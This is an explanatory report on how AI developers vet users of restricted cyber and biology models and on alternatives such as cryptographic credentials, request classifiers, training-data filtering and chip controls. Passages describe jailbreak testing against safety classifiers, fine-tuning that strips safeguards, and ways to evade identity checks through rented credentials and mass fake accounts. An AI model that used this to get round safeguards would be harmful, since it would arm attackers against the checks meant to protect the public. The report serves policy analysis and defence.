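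OpenAI's most capable cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval on top of Daybreak Red. Google is less open about how it chooses who gets access. It published no selection criteria when it restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners in July, as TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) notes.

### What a lone researcher gets

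Proving who you are through OpenAI's "trusted access" does not reduce refusals on its most capable models. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models. On GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, an individual researcher with Blue approval faces the same safeguards as everyone else. Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions.

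Even on GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue raised the completion rate for the most advanced requests in OpenAI's test only from 1.5% to 2.0%. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model itself is still trained to refuse. These refusals are less of a problem for malware analysts than for penetration testers.

Anthropic, by contrast, includes the Mythos models, its strongest public line, in all three of its access tiers, and the tier determines which tasks the safeguards allow. An independent researcher with Defense Access can therefore use these models to confirm that a flaw is real, but needs an organisation's backing to use them for an authorised penetration test.

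### How organisations vouch for their staff

An organisation applies to Anthropic through one of its owners or administrators. If it gets Defense Access, it can add as many users as it likes, and on a Team plan every user gets access automatically. OpenAI may likewise vet an enterprise as a whole instead of checking each employee's identity. Many people who use these models with reduced safeguards may therefore never have shown the developer an identity document, and the developer relies on the employer to know its own staff.

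In the higher tiers, Anthropic relies less on employers. Only members of the team named in the application can use Red Team Access. The organisation must also declare that it carries out background checks, uses company-controlled devices and restricts outgoing network connections, but it can pass this part of the check by lying.

Proof of professional work is harder to invent. A penetration-testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such proof needs all of the following:

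- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, such as an entry in a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. This is sensible when forgery is easy. The one-year rule also excludes newly registered companies, but not older ones that an applicant has bought. A contract or client reference is easier to fake than a directory entry.

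More thorough checks take longer. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has pushed Red Team decisions past that target. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days.

Approved security firms also have customers whom neither developer has vetted. Anthropic requires separate approval for services to these customers. In one type, which it calls a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and customers receive only the finished work, without writing prompts or seeing the raw output. OpenAI forbids the resale of Daybreak access, but its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a separate scheme that lets approved partners bring its cyber models into their own products and services.

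### Restricted access in biology

Developers face a similar choice in biology, where the same knowledge can help someone design a vaccine or a pathogen. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* states that Claude Fable models block professional biology and drug development queries, which leaves researchers with the less capable Opus models. Anthropic offers free and discounted subscriptions to academic and non-profit labs once it has verified their principal investigators, but this does not lift the block. To get past it, scientists need the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives access to Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research. Anthropic built the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September.

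OpenAI has gone further in opening access, though only to institutions. Its life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, became available to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access. Discovery covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, with an older model and stricter monitoring. Research covers frontier work and includes a newer model for a limited set of organisations. A lab at a US university can apply through its principal investigator, but its approval does not extend to other labs just because they have email addresses at the same university.

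A separate programme covers biological work with OpenAI's general models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to show who they are, where they work and that they have authority to apply on the institution's behalf. Their research must also fit the institution's mission. The institution must put somebody in charge of monitoring for insider threats and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These duties address a danger that no passport check can remove: a real scientist at a real institute may misuse the access or give it to somebody else.

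### What each layer adds

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that an identity check connects a real-world person to an account, while a hardware key protects that account at later logins. The key isn't evidence that the approval was right, because it would also protect the account of a fraudster who was approved with a forged passport.

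OpenAI has individuals set up at least two secure sign-in methods, including a hardware key, before they verify their identity. It also disables passwords and codes sent by text message. OpenAI announced the hardware-key rule for September 2026. Organisations follow a separate process, but the rule still applies to individual Blue users who belong to a Business workspace.

Individuals who lose Daybreak access because this protection has lapsed must verify their identity again. OpenAI also imposes a 48-hour wait on anyone who recovers an account with a backup key. Both rules make sense if the worry is account takeover. From 15 December, Anthropic will require organisations with Defense Access to use sign-in methods that resist phishing, and will no longer let them use long-lived API keys, which work for anyone who copies them.

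A passport shows its holder's name and nationality, but showing that they test software for a living takes evidence of their job. A professional certificate shows training only for the person it names, so Anthropic requires the name on the evidence to match the person or organisation it is verifying. The two kinds of evidence therefore depend on each other. Someone who successfully posed as a well-known security researcher could also present that researcher's published work as their own.

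Neither document shows what an applicant will do with the model. Anthropic therefore normally requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI also monitors accounts and limits them to approved uses. The terms of both programmes give the company grounds to remove members. Monitoring works even if the name on the account is false, as long as the misuse is recognisable.

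OpenAI doesn't present these layers as a guarantee. It acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks of misuse and misalignment (a model acting against the intentions of its users or developer), but argues that helping defenders is worth those risks. The vetting has also gone wrong at least once. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and invited their owners to reapply.

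### Why a plastic card and not a digital one?

OpenAI and Anthropic require a physical document and reject mobile driving licences and other digital IDs. Neither company gives a reason in its published rules.

Both companies refuse digital IDs along with photocopies and screenshots, so they may be treating a licence on a phone as just another picture on a screen. That would be reasonable for a check that only looks at images. But some digital licences can also send data signed by the issuing authority, and software can verify the signature without judging a picture. By refusing these licences, both companies rely on images of physical documents, which generative models can imitate, even for people who could provide signed data.

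### What the case depends on

Verified access protects people only if attackers can't get the same help without applying. The safeguards on the general models therefore have to hold. Anthropic reports that neither its own testing nor external testing of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way to get a model to ignore its restrictions). Attackers must also be unable to get comparable models elsewhere. If open-weight models catch up sooner, OpenAI's timing argument for equipping defenders now is stronger, but an identity check can keep those capabilities from attackers for less time.

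The checks also have to stop a substantial share of impostors, including those who can forge a new face and passport for every attempt. This matters most in the tiers open to individuals, where there may be no employer or business register to consult. In the organisational tiers, more depends on whether companies are what they claim to be and control their staff.

Once approved, users must keep their access to themselves, because better document checks do little about accounts that real people open and then hand over to others. Anthropic says operators who train on its models' outputs to copy their abilities often use thousands of fake accounts, so some of its customers are already willing to deceive it on a large scale.

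Finally, enough of the right people have to get access. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no employer to vouch for them, and Daybreak is not available in every region. If many such people give up or fail the check, the programmes will mainly strengthen organisations that already have security teams, while software that many people depend on stays unrepaired.

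## The case for replacing document photographs with cryptographic proof

Software can generate a convincing picture of a passport but not the digital signature that a government stores on the passport's chip. Supporters of cryptographic proof therefore want identity checks to rely on secrets that only an issuer or a device holds, instead of on images.

A digital signature depends on a pair of matching numbers called keys. The issuer uses a secret private key to compute a signature on data such as a name and a date of birth. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, and the check fails if a single letter of the data has changed. A forger who wants to sign a false name needs the private key, and better image generators don't help to find it. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, point out that neither humans nor AI systems know an efficient way to solve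 the mathematical problems that protect such keys. Nobody has proved that no such way exists, however, and a large enough quantum computer would break the signatures on most of today's passports.

Adler and colleagues add that AI can't pass for a person offline. Together, these two limits support checking signed government documents, using credentials that prove only that their holder is a distinct person, and verifying identity in person.

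### Reading a passport chip

A phone can check a chip passport in four steps:

1. The applicant scans the printed page, which contains the code that unlocks the chip. The phone then reads the holder's name, date of birth, nationality and portrait by radio.
2. Software computes a short fingerprint of each item and compares it with the fingerprints that the government signed. An altered name or portrait no longer matches.
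3. Software verifies the signature and confirms that the key behind it belongs to a real passport authority. A United Nations agency oversees the common standard, so this works in much the same way for passports from different countries.
4. On many passports, the chip also answers a fresh random challenge with a private key that never leaves it. A copy of the data on another chip can't do this.

An invented identity fails this check unless a passport authority has issued a passport in that name. A stolen or borrowed passport still passes, and reading the chip does not protect the comparison between the live face and the portrait from injection attacks.

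Many people also lack a suitable document. According to Adler and colleagues, some national ID cards carry signed chips like those in passports, but someone checking a US card remotely can often examine only a photo or video of it.

### Licences and wallets on a phone

A mobile driving licence adds a private key tied to the holder's phone, which creates the key in its secure hardware. The licensing authority signs the matching public key together with the licence data. Whenever the holder presents the licence, the phone signs a fresh challenge from the checker, usually after asking for a PIN, fingerprint or face scan. A screenshot can't sign the challenge, so it is useless without the phone. OpenAI and Anthropic still do not accept these licences.

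The authority signs a separate fingerprint for each item of data, so the holder can prove that they are over 18 without showing their address. The holder still isn't anonymous, because the signature and device key are unique to the licence and two companies could match them by comparing records. The authority can reduce this problem by issuing many single-use copies. Or the phone can send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the checker that a valid signature exists without revealing it.

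EU law requires every member state to offer citizens and residents this kind of credential through at least one EU Digital Identity Wallet, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA). The wallet is an app for proving identity, signing documents and storing credentials such as a driving licence. Using it is voluntary, and a wallet from one country should work in all the others.

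The deadline for EU countries to offer a digital identity wallet is 24 December 2026, and nearly every country will miss it. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 members had delivered one. On 26 October, a vendor's tracker, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, still showed three wallets in production and eight more in public pilots across the 37 jurisdictions it follows. Denmark's app could already verify age and identity but lacked the wallet's full functions. In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline.

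Certification probably explains why some sources count three wallets and others almost none. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as finding that nobody had deployed or certified a wallet in early 2026. ENISA put a draft certification scheme out for consultation in April, according to Interoperable Europe, an EU website on digital public services. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements in December. Germany plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on 2 January 2027 with around 40 partners, according to Liang's *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’* (2026). Estonia is further behind and expects to need about a year from May 2026 just to award the contract.

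Public services must accept the wallet from the end of 2026, and some private companies from the end of 2027. RIA's examples of affected private sectors are banking, telecommunications, healthcare, energy, transport and education. AI developers are not among them, but they could register and apply for the certificates needed to accept the wallet. During 2027 the wallet could at best be an extra option for some European customers.

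Privacy also remains in dispute. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports warnings from digital rights groups that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

### One credential per person

Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential that would let people prove they are real without giving their names. The credential certifies that the issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from that issuer.

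The proposal sets two requirements. First, an issuer may give each person only one credential and must limit theft and transfer, for example by setting expiry dates or regularly checking that the original holder still has it. Second, use of the credential must be unlinkable, meaning that neither the issuer nor the companies that accept it should be able to follow a person from one service to another, even if they pool their records.

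The limit applies per issuer, so a person may hold several credentials. If an AI company accepts five issuers, one person can open as many as five accounts. Adler and colleagues accept this because a single worldwide issuer would have too much power over who can take part in online life. They want to keep the number of credentials per person low enough to hinder mass deception while still leaving people a choice.

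### A zero-knowledge credential, worked through

Suppose Amina wants an account with an AI company, Lab A, that accepts personhood credentials from an issuer that checks chip passports. The example needs a hash function, written H, which turns any input into a string of fixed length that nobody can feasibly turn back into the input. A simplified version of the design that Adler and colleagues sketch works like this:

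1. **Enrolment.** Amina's phone picks a long random secret, s, and computes C = H(s). The issuer checks her passport, makes sure that nobody has already enrolled with it, and adds C to a public list of valid credentials. It never sees s.
2. **Proof.** Lab A sends a random challenge. Amina's phone replies with a tag, T = H(s, "Lab A"), and a zero-knowledge proof of this statement: "I know a secret whose hash is on the list, and I computed T from that same secret." The proof is tied to the challenge, so nobody can record it and use it again.
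3. **Comparison.** Lab A verifies the proof and looks for T among the tags it has stored. If T is new, Amina gets an account.

The proof convinces Lab A without revealing s or C. In the simplest designs, the checker sets a series of random puzzles that somebody without the secret can answer only by guessing. If each guess has a half chance of being right, the chance of guessing 40 in a row is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Newer designs compress the exchange into a single message.

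Amina's secret and Lab A's name always produce the same tag, which gives her away if she applies twice:

| Attempt | Tag received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amina applies to Lab A | 7f3a… | New tag, so Lab A opens an account |
| Amina applies to Lab A again with a new email address | 7f3a… | Known tag, so Lab A refuses |
| Ben applies to Lab A | c21e… | New tag, so Lab A opens an account |
| Amina applies to Lab B | 09bd… | New tag, so Lab B opens an account |

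Cryptographers call such a tag a nullifier. They borrowed the idea from digital cash, where a similar number exposes a coin that somebody spends twice.

Lab A and Lab B can't tell that 7f3a and 09bd belong to the same person, because computing either tag requires the secret s. The issuer can't tell either, even if it recorded which C it added for Amina. The secret has to be random, because if the phone computed tags from a passport number, a company could try every possible number and identify its users.

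### A ban without a name

If Amina uses her account to write malware, Lab A can close it and put 7f3a on a list of banned tags. If she tries to return with a new email address, payment card and generated face, her credential still produces 7f3a, so Lab A can keep her out without learning who she is.

The ban lasts only as long as the tag. If Amina says she has lost her phone and the issuer gives her a new credential with a new secret, she also gets a new tag. Adler and colleagues recognise this difficulty. Easy replacement weakens the issuer's limit of one credential per person, and an issuer that stores nothing about its users can't tell which old credential to cancel. Short expiry dates make stolen credentials less useful, but they also shorten bans if every renewal brings a new secret. The phone could carry the old secret over to each renewal, but someone who has really lost their phone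 has also lost the secret.

Unlinkable tags also prevent Lab A from warning Lab B about Amina. The two companies could agree to compute tags from a shared label, such as "AI labs", so that a ban at one would apply at both. But they could then match up all their other customers too, which unlinkability should prevent. And if somebody uses a model in a serious attack, investigators can't get a name from a tag. That hardly matters to a company that only wants to keep spammers from coming back, but it does matter to one that relies on the fear of being identified to deter attackers.

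### World ID and the iris

An issuer needs a way to recognise people who have already enrolled. The World project, formerly Worldcoin, uses a device called the Orb to photograph a person's irises and turn the patterns into a numerical code. If the code doesn't match anyone already enrolled, the person receives a World ID on their phone.

World had announced 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. By April 2026 Orbs had verified almost 18 million people, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026), citing Business Insider. That is less than 2% of World's original goal of a billion, and about 0.2% of the world's population. Tools for Humanity, which develops World, began laying off staff in June, as TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* also reports. In July the separate World Foundation raised $52.5 million, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52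 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026).

EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* describes an app that manages three types of proof. Only one, Proof of Human, requires a visit to an Orb. A company that accepts World ID therefore has to specify which proof it wants, because a check people can complete at home is open to the attacks an Orb visit avoids.

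World has found some customers outside AI. Tinder users can get a badge after an Orb check, and Zoom and DocuSign can use World for extra verification. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes a product for banks that combines liveness checks with cryptographic credentials and checks on AI agents. World has also open-sourced its tools for making zero-knowledge proofs on phones, according to *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026). Other issuers could use the same methods without scanning anyone's eyes.

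Regulators have objected mainly to how World collects biometric data. Kenya suspended enrolment in 2023, and in 2025 its High Court ordered the project to delete Kenyans' biometric data. Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop collecting the data in March 2024. In January 2025 Brazil's regulator barred World from paying people for iris scans, on the grounds that money could distort their consent. Adler and colleagues note that some governments later lifted their restrictions. Other companies have also faced penalties. Yoti, a British identity company, withdrew its digital ID app from Spain in September 2026 after a €950,000 fine over biometrics, according to *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (Rijo, 2026), though an appeal could bring the app back.

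Users also have to trust the Orb. World has published the device's schematics, so outsiders can study the design, but they can't tell from the schematics whether a particular Orb follows it. *Personhood credentials* also has some ties to World. Three of its authors worked at OpenAI, which is run by Sam Altman, a co-founder of Tools for Humanity. The paper discloses the connection and endorses no particular system.

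### Friends and gatherings

Some schemes use neither documents nor biometrics. In a web of trust, existing members vouch for new ones, starting from a small group whose members have been verified in some other way. Vouching is decent evidence that a person exists but weaker evidence that they have enrolled only once, because someone can get one credential through colleagues and another through a sports club. Adler and colleagues suggest adding biometrics to catch people who enroll twice, though this gives up much of what attracts users to a web of trust.

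A "pseudonym party" deals with duplicates more directly. Participants gather at the same time in different places, and each receives one credential. Nobody can attend two gatherings at once, so the organisers don't need names or iris scans. The method requires honest people at every site and participants willing to come back whenever the credentials expire.

None of these schemes has grown large. Proof of Humanity, which combines vouching with a video of the applicant, had about 17,000 members in 2022. Idena, whose members all solve puzzles at the same time, had several thousand. Both rely on tasks that AI now does well, as it can generate videos and solve many puzzles made for humans.

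### Meeting the applicant

In-person proofing needs no new cryptography. The applicant brings a document to an office, where trained staff examine it and look at the applicant's face. An image generator is little help to a forger, who needs a physical card that survives handling and somebody willing to present it. That person can make only a few attempts a day and risks arrest each time, whereas a face-swapping program can make thousands of attempts from another country.

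The company doesn't have to run the office itself. German banks, for example, have long let new customers prove their identity at a post office counter. The office can also issue a signed credential, so one visit serves many companies. In a sense a passport already works this way, because its holder at some point had to satisfy a government office. For that reason, Adler and colleagues count a passport as evidence of an offline check.

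Visiting an office in person is a greater burden for some customers than others. Somebody signing a multimillion-dollar contract for computing power can spare an afternoon, but a person who wants to try a chatbot for $20 a month will probably go elsewhere, and a volunteer programmer may live a day's journey from the nearest office. Staff also make mistakes, particularly when a visitor presents the genuine passport of someone who looks like them, and some staff will take bribes.

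### Rented and sold credentials

Signatures do not stop people from handing over their accounts. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a credential can open unlimited accounts. People in these farms would prove that they are human and then hand the accounts to bots. Something similar already happens with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Bot operators pass the puzzles to human workers, who solve each one for a fraction of a cent.

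There is little evidence on the sale of credentials themselves. Adler and colleagues cite a trade in photographs of people holding up their passports, and an estimate that the underground market for registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. That range is too wide to show much more than that the market exists. The most direct evidence is from 2023, when news outlets reported that people in poorer countries were having their irises scanned so that buyers in China could take over the resulting World IDs. People also sell verified AI accounts.

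The usual reply is that a market in real people is much smaller and more expensive than a market in generated ones. Suppose an operator needs 5,000 accounts to copy a model's abilities, and renting a credential costs $50 (an illustrative figure). The accounts would cost $250,000, and the operator would need a new person to replace each banned account. With generated identities, each extra account costs very little. The higher cost would stop most spammers, but not a company that expects to save tens of millions of dollars by copying the model. The operator would need to recruit only one in every 3,600 of the people World has verified.

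The reply also does not work against an attacker who needs only one account. Someone seeking help with a weapon or a single break-in can borrow a friend's credential, and a limit of one account per person would not prevent this.

An issuer can make lending a credential riskier by linking it to something valuable. Few people would hand a stranger the phone that signs their contracts and opens their bank account, so government wallets have some protection. An anonymous credential is easier to rent out, because a seller who never uses AI loses nothing when an AI company bans their tag. But even a wallet's owner can keep the phone and approve a single login for a fee. Companies could raise the price of renting by demanding fresh proof every day, but this would annoy honest users, and a seller paid by the month could still comply.

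### Bad issuers and bad papers

A signature shows which issuer approved a credential, but the issuer may have been wrong. Somebody who uses a forged birth certificate to get a passport receives one with a genuine chip. Similarly, if an issuer enrols people remotely using a document photograph and a selfie, an applicant with a generated face has to fool only the issuer. Every company that later checks the signature will then accept the false identity.

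Before accepting an issuer's credentials, a company therefore needs to know how the issuer enrolls people. Issuers with their own population registers can compare an application with earlier records, and issuers that require applicants to appear in person are harder to fool with forged images. The EU has an advantage because its digital identity wallets are supposed to meet the highest of its three levels of assurance.

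The technology can also be faulty. In 2017 Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 ID cards after researchers found that faulty software had generated weak keys. An attacker with enough computing power could have worked out a card's private key from its public one. Estonia fixed the cards by updating them, but for a while it could not rely on their signatures.

Dishonest issuers are harder to deal with. A corrupt official can sell real credentials, and a government can issue valid passports to its spies in invented names. Adler and colleagues suggest outside audits and argue for letting users choose among issuers. Choice protects users from a bad issuer but does less for an AI company, because attackers will go to whichever accepted issuer is easiest to fool or bribe. The company can drop that issuer, but if the credentials are unlinkable, it can't separate the invented people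 from the real ones, and everyone who enrolled there loses access. Signed documents offer little protection against a foreign intelligence service that can issue its own passports.

### People without a credential

According to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, about 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use for online transactions. Refugees are especially likely to lose their papers. A hostile government can also deny credentials to its critics, or block the hardware a private issuer needs.

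Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, providing fallback procedures and keeping credentials optional for basic services. These measures help people who lack credentials, but attackers can exploit the fallbacks. If a company demands a chip passport but accepts photographs from people who don't have one, a forger can claim not to have one. The company can limit the damage by accepting photographs for ordinary accounts and requiring a signed document or an in-person visit for tiers with more dangerous capabilities. This would shut honest people without good papers out of the upper tiers.

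### Which AI controls could use these proofs?

The answer depends on what a provider wants to learn about the customer:

| Purpose | Signed government document | Personhood credential | In-person proofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing mass sign-ups | Works, but reveals more than necessary | Works, up to one account per accepted issuer | Too slow for ordinary accounts |
| Keeping banned users out | Works if the provider can recognise the person behind a renewed document | Works without a name until the tag changes | Works if the provider keeps a biometric |
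| Sanctions screening | Supplies a reliable name | No help | Supplies a reliable name |
| Vetting a security researcher | Confirms the name on professional evidence | No help with qualifications | Confirms the name, and staff can inspect original papers |
| Finding a customer's parent company | Identifies only the person who signs | No help | Identifies only the person who attends |

Personhood credentials suit the large, low-risk part of an AI company's business. A provider that opens millions of accounts mainly wants to stop one operator from holding thousands of them. It has little use for everyone else's passports, and a stolen database of tags would harm customers far less than one of passport photographs. Deposits and rate limits can serve some of the same purpose without a credential.

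Cryptographic credentials could also help with AI agents that open accounts or buy services. Adler and colleagues suggest that an agent could carry proof that it acts for a real person, and a provider could then suspend that person's tag if the agent caused harm. This would make the person answerable to the provider, but anyone suing over the harm would still need that person's name.

Signed documents are the better choice for restricted models, where providers already ask for a name. A provider could start by reading passport chips, which many applicants have today, and add digital identity wallets as countries release them. Signatures can also strengthen evidence of an applicant's profession. An accreditation body could sign its certificates, and account holders could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they have one without revealing which certificate is theirs. An employer could sign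 a statement that an applicant works there, but so could a front company, and no issuer can certify what a customer intends to do with a model.

Cryptographic proof helps least with rules about who controls a company, because a front company's director can pass every one of these checks with a real identity. Business registers could sign their entries, and the EU wallet is also meant for businesses. Both would make forged company papers easier to catch, but a signed entry can still be false.

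## The case for controls that do not ask who the user is

A scientist with a valid passport can misuse a biology model, and a front company can have an honest director. Both would pass an identity check. Some people therefore want to control what customers do with AI, whoever they are. An AI company can screen requests or leave dangerous knowledge out of its model. A chip can report roughly where it is, and a DNA supplier can refuse to make part of a virus. More convincing forged faces don't weaken these controls. Most of them eventually need some information about the customer, though often less than a name.

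### Screening requests and answers

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can pass every request and answer to a classifier, a program that estimates how dangerous an exchange is. If the estimate gets too high, the company can cut off the answer.

Anthropic has published detailed results for classifiers that look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that cut the refusal rate to 0.05%. In ten million exchanges, that would mean 5,000 refusals instead of 38,000, and some of the 5,000 may be justified.

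The newer system works in two stages. It first applies a simple formula to the model's internal activity as the model writes, which adds almost no computation because the model has already produced that activity. If the result is suspicious, a larger classifier checks the exchange. The first stage can flag too many exchanges because a flag alone does not cause a refusal. The system also checks each answer together with the question, since some harmful answers look harmless on their own.

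Testers spent more than 1,700 hours looking for a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. None found one that produced answers matching an unguarded model's on all eight. But experts working outside the bounty programme did get past an intermediate version of the system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two techniques that worked against the older classifiers and measured how well Claude Opus 4 then answered hard science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one technique and 49% with the other. The gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find techniques that reduce performance less. Anthropic ran all these tests on its own system, and they are weak evidence about fraud or hacking, where harmful requests look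 more like ordinary ones.

### Spotting accounts that belong together

A classifier that examines one conversation at a time can't detect a task that somebody has spread over many accounts. To catch this, a company can compare payment details, network addresses, hours of activity and styles of request across accounts.

Each similarity makes a common operator more likely. Suppose that one operator runs both accounts in one out of every million pairs. The company can multiply the odds by how much more often each similarity occurs when the operator is the same. With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

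| What the company notices about two accounts | How much more common with one operator | Odds that one operator runs both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| Same network address | 5,000 times | 1 to 200 |
| Active and idle in the same minutes | 100 times | 1 to 2 |
| Same unusual wording | 1,000 times | 500 to 1 |

Together the similarities are fairly convincing, though no single one is enough. The calculation assumes the similarities are independent, which they often aren't. Two students at the same university may share a network, a timetable and a homework question. A shared payment card is stronger evidence, but families and coworkers share cards too.

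Once a company has grouped related accounts, it can apply one usage limit to all of them or run a classifier on their combined requests. AI companies already use signals that link accounts against operators who copy a model's abilities through large numbers of accounts. Users don't have to show a passport for any of this, although the bank that issued a payment card has usually checked the holder's name.

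### Making the model safe for anyone

A developer can also train the model itself to refuse. In OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, the model still refused nearly all of them after the company removed the outside filters for approved defenders.

Refusals are much weaker protection in a model that people can download and retrain. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) notes that at most several hundred steps of further training consistently undo existing safeguards. The underlying knowledge remains in the model, and retraining makes it accessible again.

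Researchers tried keeping dangerous biology knowledge out of AI models by filtering the training data. The filter flagged documents containing two or more terms from a list related to dangerous biology. One version discarded every flagged document, and another used a classifier to recheck some of them. The stricter version removed 8.42% of the documents from the main training phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

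The filtered models performed far worse on the dangerous topics and as well as before on unrelated ones. They also withstood 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood.

This is a strong result for small models. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on harmless questions that stand in for knowledge useful to a bioweapons maker. The filter also can't stop a model from using a missing fact once a user or a search tool supplies it. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics, helped with this. But no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing material.

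Filtering would probably work less well for cybersecurity than for virology. Dangerous virology is a fairly narrow body of knowledge, but a model that can repair flaws in code can usually find them too, and removing this skill would make it a poor programming assistant.

Even in biology, some people need the knowledge that filtering removes. A vaccine researcher can't do much with a model trained without virology data, so the developer may train a second model for these researchers and then has to decide who can use it. Filtering is most useful where hardly anyone has a legitimate need for the knowledge, or where the developer plans to release the model for download and will have no control over it afterwards.

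### Checking where a chip is

Controls on chips apply earlier, when somebody builds a model or runs it on their own hardware. The simplest is a location check, meant to reveal whether a buyer has smuggled chips abroad.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the usual way to check where a chip is. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply reaches a server in Singapore after four milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres. A reply from Beijing, roughly 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. Cables and network equipment also cause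 delays, so a late reply is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that checking chips' locations with software would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen are more cautious in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They call the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expect location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they warn that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

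CSET proposes that a certified third party run the servers and that inspectors visit sites where something looks wrong. A single organisation would track where each chip should be, even if the chip changes hands several times. That requires up-to-date records of who holds the chips, so the system still depends on somebody identifying the buyers.

A location check also can't show who is using a chip remotely. If a data centre in Malaysia rents its chips to a Chinese company, every chip still passes the check because it hasn't moved. The US rule of November 2026 addresses such rentals by making data centres look into who owns their customers.

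### Limiting what a chip can do

A stronger control would limit how much work a chip can do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which a licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set number of operations. When the chip has used them up, it shuts down or slows down until its operator gets another licence. A stolen chip would therefore soon lose most of its value.

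Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, discusses a design with 10,000 small security blocks spread across a chip, each able to disable an essential part of it. Together, the blocks would take up less than 1% of the space on an Nvidia H100. But nobody has built a working prototype of on-chip metering, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

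Mistakes in hardware are also expensive to fix. An AI company can replace a faulty classifier with a software update, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that flawed chip security could mean replacing millions of chips.

Licences don't avoid identity either, because whoever issues them has to decide which operators qualify. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button" that would let governments stop dangerous training runs, partly through limits built into chips. They acknowledge that some of the hardware isn't ready, and their plan still includes know-your-customer checks.

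### Recognising a training run

A compute provider may also want to know whether a customer is training a model or only running one. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that providers could probably tell from data they already had, without looking at the customer's code. It was less clear whether this would work against customers who disguised their training.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a classifier meant to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Training a model takes about three times as much computation as running it on the same amount of text, because training also involves working out how to adjust the model. The extra computation is hard to hide in the power readings.

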